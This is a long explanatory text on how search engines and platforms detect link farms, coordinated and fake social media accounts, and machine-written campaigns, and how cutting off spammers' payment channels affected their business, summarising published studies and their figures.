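Truncated PageRank uses another feature of link farms. Farm pages usually have few links from anywhere else, so a target's support is concentrated one or two links away. An honestly popular page has supporters with supporters of their own, and in large samples of the web the number of new supporters at each distance keeps growing until 8 to 12 links away. In *Web Spam Detection*, Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues therefore recomputed PageRank without the rank that arrives over the shortest paths, and many spam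 sites lost a large part of their score.

A target that links back to its farm can largely escape this test. Its rank circulates through the loop repeatedly, so much of it arrives over long paths, and removing the short ones leaves the target about as far above the average page as before. Becchetti and colleagues also counted the distinct pages at each distance from the target. That count is harder to manipulate because each page counts only once, at its shortest distance.

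They tried these measures on 5,344 British hosts that one of them had classified by hand in about three days. A classifier using only simple link counts caught 73 to 74 percent of the spam hosts and wrongly flagged 2 to 3 percent of the normal ones. Adding PageRank and truncated PageRank raised the detection rate to 77 to 78 percent, and using every measure together raised it to 80 to 81 percent. The simple counts alone caught most of the spam hosts, which suggests that many spammers in 2002 were not hiding their farms.

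### Spreading distrust backwards

If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to spam is probably spam itself. BadRank, a method some search engine marketers believed a commercial engine was using, starts from known spam pages and follows links backwards. Each spam page passes on 85 percent of its bad score, divided equally among the pages that link to it. A page with one stray link to a popular spam site picks up very little, far less than a page that exists to support a dozen spam sites.

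Penalizing pages for linking to spam protects honest site owners because, as Castillo and Davison point out, authors control the links on their own pages. They can't stop spammers from linking to them, so a penalty for receiving bad links would let spammers damage their rivals. A link farm page can avoid the penalty for linking to spam only by not linking to its target, and then it can't raise the target's ranking.

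In *Web Spam Detection with Anti-Trust Rank*, Krishnan and Raj compared the two directions on 18.5 million British pages from 2002. They started TrustRank from 40 good seeds and their own backward method from 40 spam seeds, then used each method to list the pages most likely to be spam. The backward method was more accurate at every list length they tried, and the spam it found had more than six times the average PageRank of the spam TrustRank found. The backward method also became much better with more seeds.

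The test probably favoured the method. Nobody could label 18.5 million pages by hand, so a page counted as spam if its address contained a string such as "viagra" or "casino". This rule gave 52,285 spam pages, 0.28 percent of the total, and the 40 spam seeds came from the same list. Spammers who put "casino" in one address probably also put it in the addresses of pages linking there, so the method was tested on spam that resembled its seeds.

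Distrust also loses its meaning over fewer steps than trust does. In an experiment that Castillo and Davison cite, trust worked best when it travelled many steps through a network, while distrust worked best when it travelled only one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam*, noted that using good and bad seeds together should work better than using either alone, but that few researchers had managed it.

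Judging hosts partly by their neighbours did help. Becchetti and colleagues trained a classifier on the text and links of a later collection of British hosts, which volunteers had labelled, and then adjusted each host's result according to its neighbours' results. The adjustment raised the share of spam hosts caught from 78.7 to 88.4 percent, but it also raised the share of normal hosts wrongly flagged from 5.7 to 6.3 percent. That is about one normal host in sixteen, far too many for a search engine to remove flagged hosts without a further check.

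### How spammers got good sites to link to them

The labelled hosts also allow a check on approximate isolation. Almost all the normal hosts linked mostly to other normal hosts, and more than 85 percent of the spam hosts got over 70 percent of their incoming links from spam. These figures cover only links between labelled hosts. The assumption described the web of 2006 well. It was also an obvious target for spammers, because a single link from a good site gives the target trust, lowers its spam mass and adds distant supporters.

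One way to get such links is a honey pot, a set of pages with useful content and hidden links to spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention copies of Unix documentation. Even careful authors link to these pages in good faith because the visible content is useful, and the trust flows on to the spam. The copies of the Open Directory may have had the same purpose.

Message boards and blog comments take less effort to exploit, since anyone can write on them. Spammers can use them to place their own links on good sites. Search engines introduced "nofollow", a label that site owners can attach to a link so that it does not count as an endorsement. This let site owners separate their own links from their visitors', although Castillo and Davison observed in 2011 that its use was not widespread. Spammers can get around the label by breaking into a site and placing a link that looks like the owner's.

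Spammers also paid for links. Becchetti and colleagues mention advertising on honest sites, and some site owners sold plain links. The whole method depends on site owners' judgement about what to link to, but here the owner of a good page links to a bad one for money. Google's Penguin update of 2012 targeted sites that had bought or exchanged links.

Expired domains undermine the assumption because links can outlast the sites they were made for. When a spammer buys a charity's lapsed domain, the links that schools and newspapers made to the charity lead to the spammer's site. Wu and colleagues warn that a spammer may also have taken over a domain that is still on the seed list. Choosing seeds with a real organisation behind them, as Gyöngyi and colleagues did, makes this less likely but limits how many seeds there can be. A larger set covers more of the web but gives spammers more sites to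 take over.

### The price of a link

All these responses take more resources than making pages. Under ordinary PageRank, a spammer with no outside links could use a script to generate 1,000 pages and raise one page's score to 460 times the average. When trust comes only from the seeds, those 1,000 pages contribute nothing, so the spammer has to obtain an outside link. Linking the target page and the farm to each other still multiplies whatever trust arrives from outside by 3.6, but one farm page is enough for that, and any honest site whose home page and inner pages link to each other gets the same benefit.

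Each such link takes separate work. The spammer has to find a site owner who will sell, a server with a security hole, or a lapsed domain that still has good links, and other spammers are bidding for the same ones. A site that sells too many links can also lose its own ranking. Comparing links with text, Becchetti and colleagues similarly argued that a spammer can copy an entire website and change a few links on each page quite cheaply, while building and maintaining a link farm across several domains is likely to cost more.

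The published tests used crawls from 2001 to 2006, when spammers had no reason to hide from methods that did not yet exist. Search engines have not said how much they rely on trust propagation, and Castillo and Davison reported a general belief that by 2011 PageRank itself played only a small part in the final ranking. Spammers' spending is better evidence, because they would not have paid for links and old domains if pages they made themselves had worked as well. Google still issues separate updates against link spam, so the cost has not stopped them entirely.

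Language models make some of these routes easier. A model can write a farm's pages with almost no work from the spammer, though this gains the spammer little if those pages carry no trust. It can also write the documentation or how-to guide for a honey pot, which used to take the most work unless the spammer stole it. Somebody on a trusted site still has to find the guide and decide it is worth linking to.

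## Do the connections between accounts still expose machine-written networks?

Accounts on a social network are connected when they befriend or follow one another, repost the same messages, share the same web links or act at the same hours. Researchers have searched these connections much as search engines searched the links between pages. A language model can remove some of them at almost no cost by rewording every post and spreading the posts over the day. Others survive because an organiser still has to push one client's message from a limited number of accounts and machines. Only the platform can see most of the surviving connections, and none of them shows whether the people behind the accounts hid what they were doing.

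### Building a coordination graph

A coordination graph joins accounts whose actions are more alike than chance allows. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general recipe that needs no labelled examples of fake accounts:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would rarely have in common, such as reposting the same obscure messages, and drop accounts that are too inactive to judge.
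2. Record which account did what, giving rare actions more weight than popular ones.
3. Compare every pair of accounts and join those that resemble each other, with a stronger link for a closer resemblance.
4. Cut the links below a threshold. Accounts that are still connected form a suspected group.

The weights can come from inverse document frequency, which search engines use to weight words. Among a million accounts, a web page that half of them shared gets a weight of ln 2, or about 0.7, and a page that only ten of them shared gets ln 100,000, or about 11.5. Sharing an obscure blog post therefore makes two accounts look much more alike, while sharing the day's main news story barely changes their similarity.

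Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to five sets of Twitter data. In one, they looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections, and found 1,809. They chose hashtags because they expected organisers to paraphrase their messages with a language model such as GPT-2 but keep the hashtags, which aim the post at an audience. In another, they compared the colours of pictures posted about the Hong Kong protests, which let them match cropped or brightened copies. They found three clusters with 315 accounts, on both sides of the dispute. In a third, they looked for accounts that passed user names among themselves, and found six that had shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The six apparently tried to raise money from both camps.

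A bot detector would have missed many of these accounts. The researchers had bot-detector scores for three cases, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts scored as human.

The weak step is the threshold for keeping links between accounts. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1 percent of links for pictures and the strongest 0.5 percent for reposts and posting times. A percentage cutoff always keeps some links, so it would produce suspects even among unrelated accounts. The researchers recommend inspecting each group by hand and left a proper test against chance for later work.

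### How often strangers match by accident

The size of the problem is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose that 10,000 web pages are equally popular and that two accounts each share 20 of them, choosing independently. On average they have 20 × 20/10,000 = 0.04 pages in common. The chance that they have exactly five in common is

P = C(20, 5) × C(9,980, 15) / C(10,000, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the ways to pick five of the other account's 20 pages and 15 of the 9,980 that it did not share, and the denominator counts every possible choice of 20. The answer is about 2.8 in 10 billion, and adding the chances of six or more hardly changes it. (The usual shortcut, a Poisson approximation, gives about 8 in 10 billion. It is too high because it ignores the fact that each match uses up one of the 20 pages.)

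Two accounts can have five pages in common without coordinating. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and about 140 of those pairs would have at least five pages in common by accident. Lowering the threshold to four would let through about 27,000 accidental pairs, while raising it to six would reduce the expected number to about half a pair. A platform can therefore limit accidental matches by raising the threshold slightly as the number of accounts grows.

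A threshold of five shared pages is much less reliable when accounts have shared interests. If two fans of the same band, or two supporters of the same party, each choose 20 pages at random from the same 200, the chance that they share five or more is about 3.5 percent. Giving rare pages more weight does not help and may make the problem worse, because a page can be popular within such a group and almost unknown outside it.

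### Trust among friends

A coordination graph flags accounts because they resemble one another. Researchers also tried the opposite approach, starting from accounts known to be genuine, as TrustRank does with web pages. They were looking for Sybil accounts, the many false identities that a single party controls.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes a method called SybilRank. It works on networks where both people must agree to a friendship. Moderators check some accounts by hand, and SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends. After enough rounds, the trust of every account, real or fake, would be proportional to its number of friends. But SybilRank stops after a few rounds, while most of the trust is still among genuine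 users. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose trust has spread evenly among genuine users, so that each holds an amount t for every friend. In one round, t then flows across each friendship between a genuine user and a fake. If there are g such friendships and the method runs for w rounds, the fakes receive at most g × w × t. If the fakes have F friends in total, counting each fake's friends separately, their average trust per friend is at most

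t × g × w / F

With 50 friends each, 1,000 fakes have an F of 50,000. If only 500 of those friendships are with genuine users, then after 20 rounds the fakes have at most a fifth of the trust per friend that genuine users have, and they sink to the bottom of the ranking. If all 50,000 are with genuine users, the fakes catch up after one round. Friendships among the fakes raise F without changing g, so a dense cluster makes fakes easier to find here, although it helps a link farm under PageRank.

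Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on the complete August 2011 friendship graph of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. The graph had 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They divided it into 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each, and used those that passed as seeds. They looked for seeds in every community because genuine users with few friends outside their own community could otherwise look like a cluster of fakes.

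The researchers inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts on Tuenti, and all were fake. They then sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000, working upwards. Every sampled account in the lowest block was fake, as were about 90 percent of those in the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share dropped abruptly to about half and then to about a tenth. Tuenti had 14 full-time employees checking accounts that users had reported, and only about 5 percent of those accounts were fake. The researchers estimated that staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes by checking the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and about 10,300 hours to find as many through user reports.

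These figures measure only precision. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many ranked high enough to escape detection. The researchers attribute the sudden drop to fakes that had befriended many real users. They also excluded very new accounts before ranking, because genuine newcomers have few friends too. That exclusion would cover a lot of the spam on X, where the median coordinated Chinese-language account lasted less than two days.

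SybilRank did much worse in a later trial on the same network. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 43 percent of the 20,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake. Fake accounts may have had more friends by then, or Tuenti, which was already using SybilRank, may have removed the ones that were easiest to catch. The paper's own system reached 95 percent. It predicts which genuine users are likely to accept a fake's friend request, using details such as their number of friends and how recently they updated their profiles, and gives those users' friendships less weight so that less trust passes through them to the fakes. An organiser can't change these details, because they come from the profiles of the people he is trying to befriend and not from his own accounts, which he can rewrite at will.

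### The well-connected fakes of Renren

The assumption that fakes have few genuine friends failed badly on Renren, a Facebook-like Chinese social network with 120 million users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren had banned, around 100,000 of them with the help of the researchers' own detector. Most had no friendship with any other fake. The paper gives the share as over 70 percent in one place and 80 percent in another, and its count of the largest connected group implies about 86 percent.

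Even the fake accounts that were friends with one another did not form the kind of cluster that the detection methods needed. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with about 135,000 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with ordinary users, or 155 per account. Yang and colleagues checked the order in which 1,000 of these accounts had added friends and found the other fakes scattered almost at random through it. The operators had apparently linked their accounts by accident. Their software looked for popular users, who are more likely to accept friend requests from strangers, and some of the popular users it found were other people's fakes.

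Tuenti admitted new members by invitation only, so every fake account began with at least one friend, the account that had invited it. Renren was open to everyone. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, and most large platforms today are open, like Renren.

The way the fakes made friends exposed them more reliably than who those friends were. On Renren, users accepted 26 percent of the fakes' friend requests on average, compared with 79 percent of those from ordinary users. A limit of 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70 percent of the fakes in a labelled sample without flagging anyone genuine. An ordinary user's friends also tend to know one another, while a fake's friends mostly do not. A rule that combined these signals caught 98.7 percent of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of 1,000 ordinary users. Applied unchanged to the whole network,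 the rule would have wrongly flagged about 600,000 users at that error rate, but the version Renren deployed adjusted its thresholds as it ran.

An organiser can easily slow down his accounts' friend requests, but he can't control whether strangers accept them. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, which detects fake accounts from whom a new account asks to be friends and how those people respond. On Facebook, it separated fake from genuine users with an AUROC above 0.9 when the new accounts had sent only a few requests. Agents that chat with people for weeks before sending a request might raise their acceptance rate, though nobody has published a test of this.

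None of this carries over directly to X or Instagram, where following a public account needs no consent. The accounts a fake follows are no evidence that anyone trusts it, just as a spam page's outgoing links are no evidence of its quality. Only the follows it receives from genuine users count as evidence of trust.

### When models run the accounts

Researchers can now simulate a campaign run by language models and see which connections appear between the accounts. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Southern California and two other universities, put 50 agents on a simulated version of Twitter. Ten of them had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with preferences taken from real Twitter accounts, and half of them were sympathetic to the campaign.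 The researchers ran the 50-round simulation three times under each of three conditions.

In the first condition, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. Nobody told them how to coordinate, but they did. When they did not know who was on the team, 82 percent of their reposts went to teammates, and when they did know, 96 percent did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the sets of posts that two campaign agents reposted was 0.28 in the first condition, 0.31 in the second and 0.35 in the third, while for ordinary agents it stayed at 0.11. The campaign agents' wording was also much more alike than the ordinary agents' (0.89 to 0.91, against about 0.62).

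So agents left to themselves recreate the patterns that coordination graphs are used to find. But Orlando and colleagues only told their agents to spread a message, and an organiser who has lost accounts before would also tell them to avoid detection. Some overlap was also unavoidable with only 50 accounts and few posts to choose from.

*BotSim*, another simulation, used a language model to run a botnet. Detectors trained on traditional bot datasets lost accuracy on it, according to *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026).

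Antonakaki and Ioannidis published the most direct test of coordination detection in October 2026. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service on which channels broadcast to subscribers. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts involving Gaza and Iran. They then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data, so they knew which channels belonged to the campaigns. Each campaign channel copied the style of a real one, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and added up to four posts a day pushing an invented claim. The table gives each detector's AUROC at separating campaign channels from real ones.

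| What the detector compares | Campaign it finds | Change that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied text: 1.00 | Each channel rewords the text: 0.36 to 0.53 |
| The same web link within an hour | Shared link: 1.00 | No link: no use |
| Posts in the same two minutes | All post within five minutes: 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded claims about a named group: 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague claims without names: 0.74 to 0.80 |
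| Similar meaning, in English or Russian | Four posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87 to 0.94 |

An organiser loses nothing by rewording posts, staggering them and dropping the link, and together these changes leave the first three detectors doing no better than chance. Comparing the meaning of posts works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and the others in English, because the organiser can't change the meaning without changing the campaign.

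The last figure in the table makes the detector look better than it was. With one vague post a day, on average at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80 percent of the quietest campaign's channels, the detector would also have had to flag 16.6 percent of the real ones, including 30 percent of those offering alternative views of geopolitics but none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared words made the opposite mistake during the war between Israel and Iran, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels. Most of the real channels each detector flagged repeat the same news agencies or one another.

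A channel that gets this cover by posting its message once a day instead of four times delivers a quarter as many messages. The organiser could add channels to make up for this, but the study did not test whether a larger network of quiet channels would stand out.

In a second experiment, a language model wrote the posts of the ordinary channels as well. No detector could then find the campaigns, and even comparing the meaning of posts gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity to one another than the real ones did. The experiment probably overstates the effect on real platforms, where people use several models and have different things to say, but the effect is still a concern because honest users are turning to models too. Some ordinary channels that followed campaign channels also began repeating the campaign's claims in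 their own words, and the detector then flagged several of them as part of the campaign.

### Timing fades, and the target stays

Organisers on X already seem to be giving up synchrony. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Attentional DoS*, studied accounts that repost a message, undo the repost and repost it again, which puts the same message back into their followers' feeds. Among popular posts that X labelled as Japanese from April 2025 to March 2026, they singled out those targeted by several accounts that had each done this to at least 100 different posts. At the start of the period, closely timed bursts of reposting dominated 19.2 percent of the newly targeted posts. From October 2025 the figure was between 3.1 and 4.8 percent, and the gaps between reposts had moved towards 24 hours.

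The accounts remained easy to identify because they kept appearing together. Among accounts that repeatedly reposted the same post, 2.4 percent (8,685 accounts) produced 88 percent of the repeated account-post pairs. Nearly all of the activity promoted Chinese-language commercial spam. The researchers note that 84 percent of the accounts active in the quick bursts also reposted on the daily schedule, so the same operators may have changed their timing, though the researchers did not follow individual accounts over time to check. This overlap suggests that spammers will change their timing before they stop reusing accounts, because they have to replace each account they discard.

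The way accounts change their behaviour over time may also help expose a network. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, write each account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. They split the string into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, measure how much each session differs from the one before, and record how often large and small changes occur. Genuine accounts change moderately, while bots often change very little or very abruptly, for instance when an operator starts using an old account for a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign also tend to change in the same way.

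They tested this on 32 campaigns that Twitter had exposed before it became X. They scored it by F1, an average of precision and recall that is 1 for a perfect detector. The behaviour-change method averaged 0.88. Among older methods, comparing posting times scored 0.76, comparing hashtags 0.56 and comparing reposts 0.53. On fox8, the botnet that used ChatGPT, comparing reposts or posting times reached 0.99, higher than the behaviour-change method's 0.94.

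The comparison favours the behaviour-change method, which was trained on labelled accounts from the same campaign it then had to detect, with only the account being tested left out. A platform has such labels only after it has caught part of a network. Each test also used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, whereas campaign accounts make up a far smaller share in practice. An organiser who knew about the method could let each agent develop its own habits, although he would have to keep those habits distinct whenever he moved all his accounts to a new client's cause.

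The shared target is the most durable signal in these studies, because the client is paying for messages about it. An organiser can weaken the signal by having his accounts talk about other things as well, but they then post fewer messages for the client. The signal is useful only where people choose what to talk about. In a regulator's comment docket, genuine citizens and the contractor's invented ones all address the same rule, so a shared target does not distinguish them.

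### What only the platform can see

Rewriting a post does not change the phone or server that sent it. A platform can record each account's device, network address, sign-up time and any payment details, and it can connect accounts that have these in common, just as it can connect accounts that post the same links.

Connections between accounts have long helped expose spammers. Cao and colleagues describe BotGraph, a system that found spammers' webmail accounts because their network addresses were closely correlated. Pacheco and colleagues list account creation dates among the traces that can reveal coordination. That trace can be strong when operators are careless, as with the Chinese-language spam accounts on X that were created only seconds apart.

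Each trace also has innocent explanations. A university or a mobile phone company may put thousands of people behind one address, and a family may share a tablet. On a platform with 100,000 new accounts a day, one opens every 0.9 seconds on average, so creation a few seconds apart doesn't suggest that two accounts are linked unless other evidence has already singled them out. Payment details are less ambiguous, but only accounts that buy advertising or collect a share of revenue have to supply them, and the Israeli network that Meta removed bought hardly any advertising.

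An organiser has to remove these traces separately for each account. A model can reword ten thousand posts for almost no money, but he has to give each of a thousand accounts its own device, address and sign-up history, and one mistake can link two of them. An account he buys from a dealer comes with a history that somebody else made, and other buyers' accounts may share that history.

The clearest deployed example is a system at a major video platform. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's research site, describes the system without naming the platform. The system groups related accounts and looks for patterns typical of mass-produced synthetic content, and the platform removes groups in which such content is common. The company has also tuned language models to track new kinds of spam. In six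 months the platform removed 50,000 groups with 130,000 channels, and the number of cases needing human review fell by half.

Liu and colleagues say that judging videos one at a time fails against spammers who generate a slightly different version for every channel, so their system starts from the relations between accounts. They do not say what makes two accounts related, and publishing that would help spammers. They also do not report how often the system removes channels wrongly. The groups averaged only 2.6 channels, so either most operators ran only a few channels or the system often found only part of a network. The channels were also spam, which a platform can judge by its content, unlike astroturf.

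### Fans and activists coordinate too

Coordination is normal in politics. Unions, churches and fan clubs ask their members to post the same thing on the same day, so a method that detects coordination will flag them too. The largest group in Pacheco and colleagues' hashtag data was 404 accounts that had posted through the app Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. Their smallest groups included two accounts that had shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare organisation. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish malicious campaigns from honest ones.

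Meta defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as accounts working together "where the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, point out that most researchers can measure only the coordination. Their data on the 2019 British general election labelled accounts that were unusually similar to others, but they could not tell which of these were fake, so they classed them only as coordinated. The number of coordinated accounts reported in election studies often includes both party activists and fake accounts, in unknown proportions.

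Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, treat concealment as a separate question for investigators to ask after examining the content, the accounts and their coordination. They note that people can also act in similar ways without an organiser, as when thousands respond to a news event at once. Since nobody can observe intent directly, they recommend gathering several kinds of evidence. They also warn against treating every hidden identity as a sign of guilt, because people living under a repressive government may need to hide theirs.

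Checking whether the same accounts appear together over time helps separate some innocent cases from spam. Toya and colleagues found that the post with the most repeat reposters in their data, 18,874, was a Japanese convenience store chain's giveaway, which people could enter every day. By that count alone, it looked like the largest attack of the year. But almost none of the entrants habitually reposted other things, while the spam accounts appeared together on post after post. Fans of one band or members of one party also appear together repeatedly, so this test is better at distinguishing shoppers from spammers than fans or activists.

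Shared infrastructure helps more, because sincere supporters rarely run their accounts from the same machine. If 10,000 fans all choose their links from the same 200 pages, they form about 50 million pairs, of which about 1.7 million have five or more links in common. If one pair in 10,000 also shares a device or an address innocently, about 170 pairs match on both. The real number would be higher, because couples and flatmates who share a router often have similar opinions. It would still be small enough for people to check, and a network of a thousand accounts run from one office would stand out.

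Cyborg propaganda, in which real people post text that an organiser's model wrote for them, escapes this combination. Each member has their own phone, home connection and long-standing account. If they post through the organiser's app, the platform can see the app's name, as it could with Backfire Trump. If they paste the text in by hand, the only connection left is that they all say much the same thing, which is also true of people who simply agree.

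## Did it work to attack the money behind search spam?

Most search engine spammers are trying to make money, so a high ranking is worth nothing to them until somebody pays. They can use scripts to generate pages, links and host names in bulk, but not to open bank accounts. From about 2006, researchers traced how spam pages made money to find out which parts of the business would be hard to replace. Closing the accounts that received customers' card payments did the most damage, as long as somebody kept doing it. Seizing web addresses and putting warnings on search results did much less, because spammers had spare addresses ready and the warnings covered few of the pages.

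### How a spam page earns money

The spam page in the search results is usually a doorway to another site. The spammer puts it on a free hosting service, or breaks into a respectable site and hides it there. The search engine's crawler sees a page full of keywords, while a person who clicks on the result ends up at the other site. Researchers call this cloaking.

Some of these sites show adverts, and the spammer earns a little for each click. Others are shops selling pills, pirated software or fake handbags. A spammer who finds customers for drugs or software usually works on commission for an affiliate programme, a company that builds the shops, collects the payments and ships the goods. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, put the usual commission on drugs at 40 percent of the sale.

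Most customers pay by card. Their bank sends the money through the Visa or MasterCard network to the seller's bank, where the seller needs a merchant account to receive card payments. Banks regard online pharmacies as high-risk customers. The firms that will handle their payments can charge 10 percent or more of each sale, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months in case customers dispute the charges. A programme that takes $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back, and may lose it all if the bank closes the account.

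### Following the adverts

In *Spam Double-Funnel*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2007) traced the advertising money. In October 2006, three of the top ten results for "cheap ticket" on Microsoft's search engine were spam pages, and all three carried adverts for Orbitz, a well-known travel company. Orbitz was unlikely to be buying adverts from spammers directly, so the researchers clicked on the adverts and recorded every address the browser passed through. The clicks went through a small group of IP addresses, then through the advertising company LookSmart, and then to Orbitz.

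They repeated this on a larger scale with 1,000 search terms that spammers had been promoting in forum comments. Among the top 50 results on three search engines, they found 12,635 spam pages, or 11.6 percent of all results and 30.8 percent of those for drugs. Of these pages, 5,172 displayed a total of 72,239 adverts. More than 80 percent of the adverts sent their clicks to two blocks of IP addresses that shared one registration record. When they clicked on one advert from each page, three advertising companies handled 59 percent of the clicks.

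A second set of 1,000 search terms came from those on which legitimate advertisers bid most. Only 15 percent of these terms were also in the first set, and the leading advertisers were mostly different, but the same three companies handled 68 percent of the clicks. Thousands of advertisers and millions of doorway pages depended on a few intermediary firms.

Wang, Ma and colleagues suggested that the two IP blocks might be the best place to attack search spam, but they did not test this. Relying on a few suppliers makes spammers vulnerable only if they can't easily find new ones. Forwarding clicks takes some servers and a contract with an advertising company. The study does not show how long a replacement would have taken to set up.

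### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, studied both concentration and the cost of replacement, using evidence from email spam. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages, visited the sites, and identified the affiliate programme behind each shop. They also made more than 100 purchases and obtained bank records for 76 of them, which led to only 13 banks.

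Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised in spam, weighted by spam volume. Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan alone handled over 60 percent. These are shares of advertising, not sales, and they assume that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which the purchases supported with two exceptions.

Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, with a single Russian registrar having sold almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But spammers could buy new domains in bulk for under a dollar each and switch registrars easily. Bank accounts took longer to replace. The researchers could not find anyone who would open a merchant account for such a business in less than five days, and opening one directly with a bank could take weeks. They kept buying from the main programmes for another four months. Many programmes changed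 banks in that time, but the researchers saw only one bank they had not seen before.

The 95 percent figure can't be applied directly to search spam. But the payment system was often the same, because affiliate programmes paid commission on customers from either source and processed all their sales through their own merchant accounts.

### When the accounts closed

Visa tightened its rules for high-risk sellers in June 2011, and owners of drug and software brands began to complain about individual merchant accounts. A brand owner bought something from a shop and used the card record to identify the shop's account. Visa then told the seller's bank to act or face a fine. Each purchase cost a few tens of dollars, and nearly all the accounts fell out of use within 30 days of the complaint.

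To measure what happened next, McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes over two years, and 429 went through. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints, which let them compare accounts that drew a complaint with accounts that fell out of use for other reasons. The table shows the result of their next purchases from the same programme.

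| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove both kinds of seller away from their banks. PharmCash, a medium-sized drug programme, had one account in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011, and it lost both within two months. It opened a new account at each bank, lost those after another round of complaints, and moved to two banks in China. With each move it lost sales while it couldn't take payments, and probably also the money the old bank was holding.

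Complaints did not stop the drug sellers from taking payments, and the sellers were no more likely to stop accepting orders after a complaint than after losing an account for some other reason. The software sellers did worse, but the 38 percent is only six of 16 accounts, and some shops may have refused orders because they had spotted the researchers. Stronger evidence comes from the sellers themselves. The operators of one software programme told their spammers that it was closing until they found a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programmes had closed.

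McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to how the brand owners acted. One large software maker complained about every programme and then about each new account, so banks had no reason to accept these sellers. Drug companies' complaints were less complete, and the drug trade was bigger, more profitable and more sophisticated.

The surviving sellers found ways around the complaints, but most of these cost them customers or added risk:

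- Some drug programmes phoned new customers or asked for a photo of their identity card, to keep out undercover buyers. One spammer reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were now being completed.
- Others replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, so that the brand's owner had less to complain about. Fewer customers know the generic name.
- Programmes had their banks record drug sales as cosmetics or groceries. In 2010, close to 90 percent of drug payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 about 70 percent carried a false one. Banks that discover this close the account without needing a brand owner's complaint.
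- Two software programmes simply stopped selling the complaining company's products. They kept their banks and went on selling pirated copies of other companies' software.

Only the last of these was cheap, and it would have failed if the other software companies had complained as well.

### Fake handbags and seized shops

Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, directly studied search spam for counterfeit luxury goods. A handbag that retails for $2,400 sells as a fake for $250 and may cost $20 to make. From November 2013 to July 2014, they searched Google daily for 16 brands or types of product, using 100 search terms for each, and examined the top 100 results. They found 2.77 million results that led to counterfeit shops, through 27,008 doorway sites and 7,484 shops. In the five worst-affected groups, spam peaked at 31 to 42 percent of results.

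To find out who was behind the shops, the researchers labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier on the pages' underlying code, which each operator tended to reuse. The classifier identified 52 campaigns, which accounted for 58 percent of the spam results but only 11 percent of the shops. The owners of the other shops remained unknown.

The researchers estimated sales from order numbers, which the shops issued in sequence. If a test order receives number 1,200 and another a week later receives 1,271, customers have started 70 orders in between. They placed 1,408 test orders at 290 shops, stopping before payment. The counts are upper limits on sales, because shops issued order numbers before customers paid, but they can still show whether orders rose or fell after a search engine or a brand owner acted.

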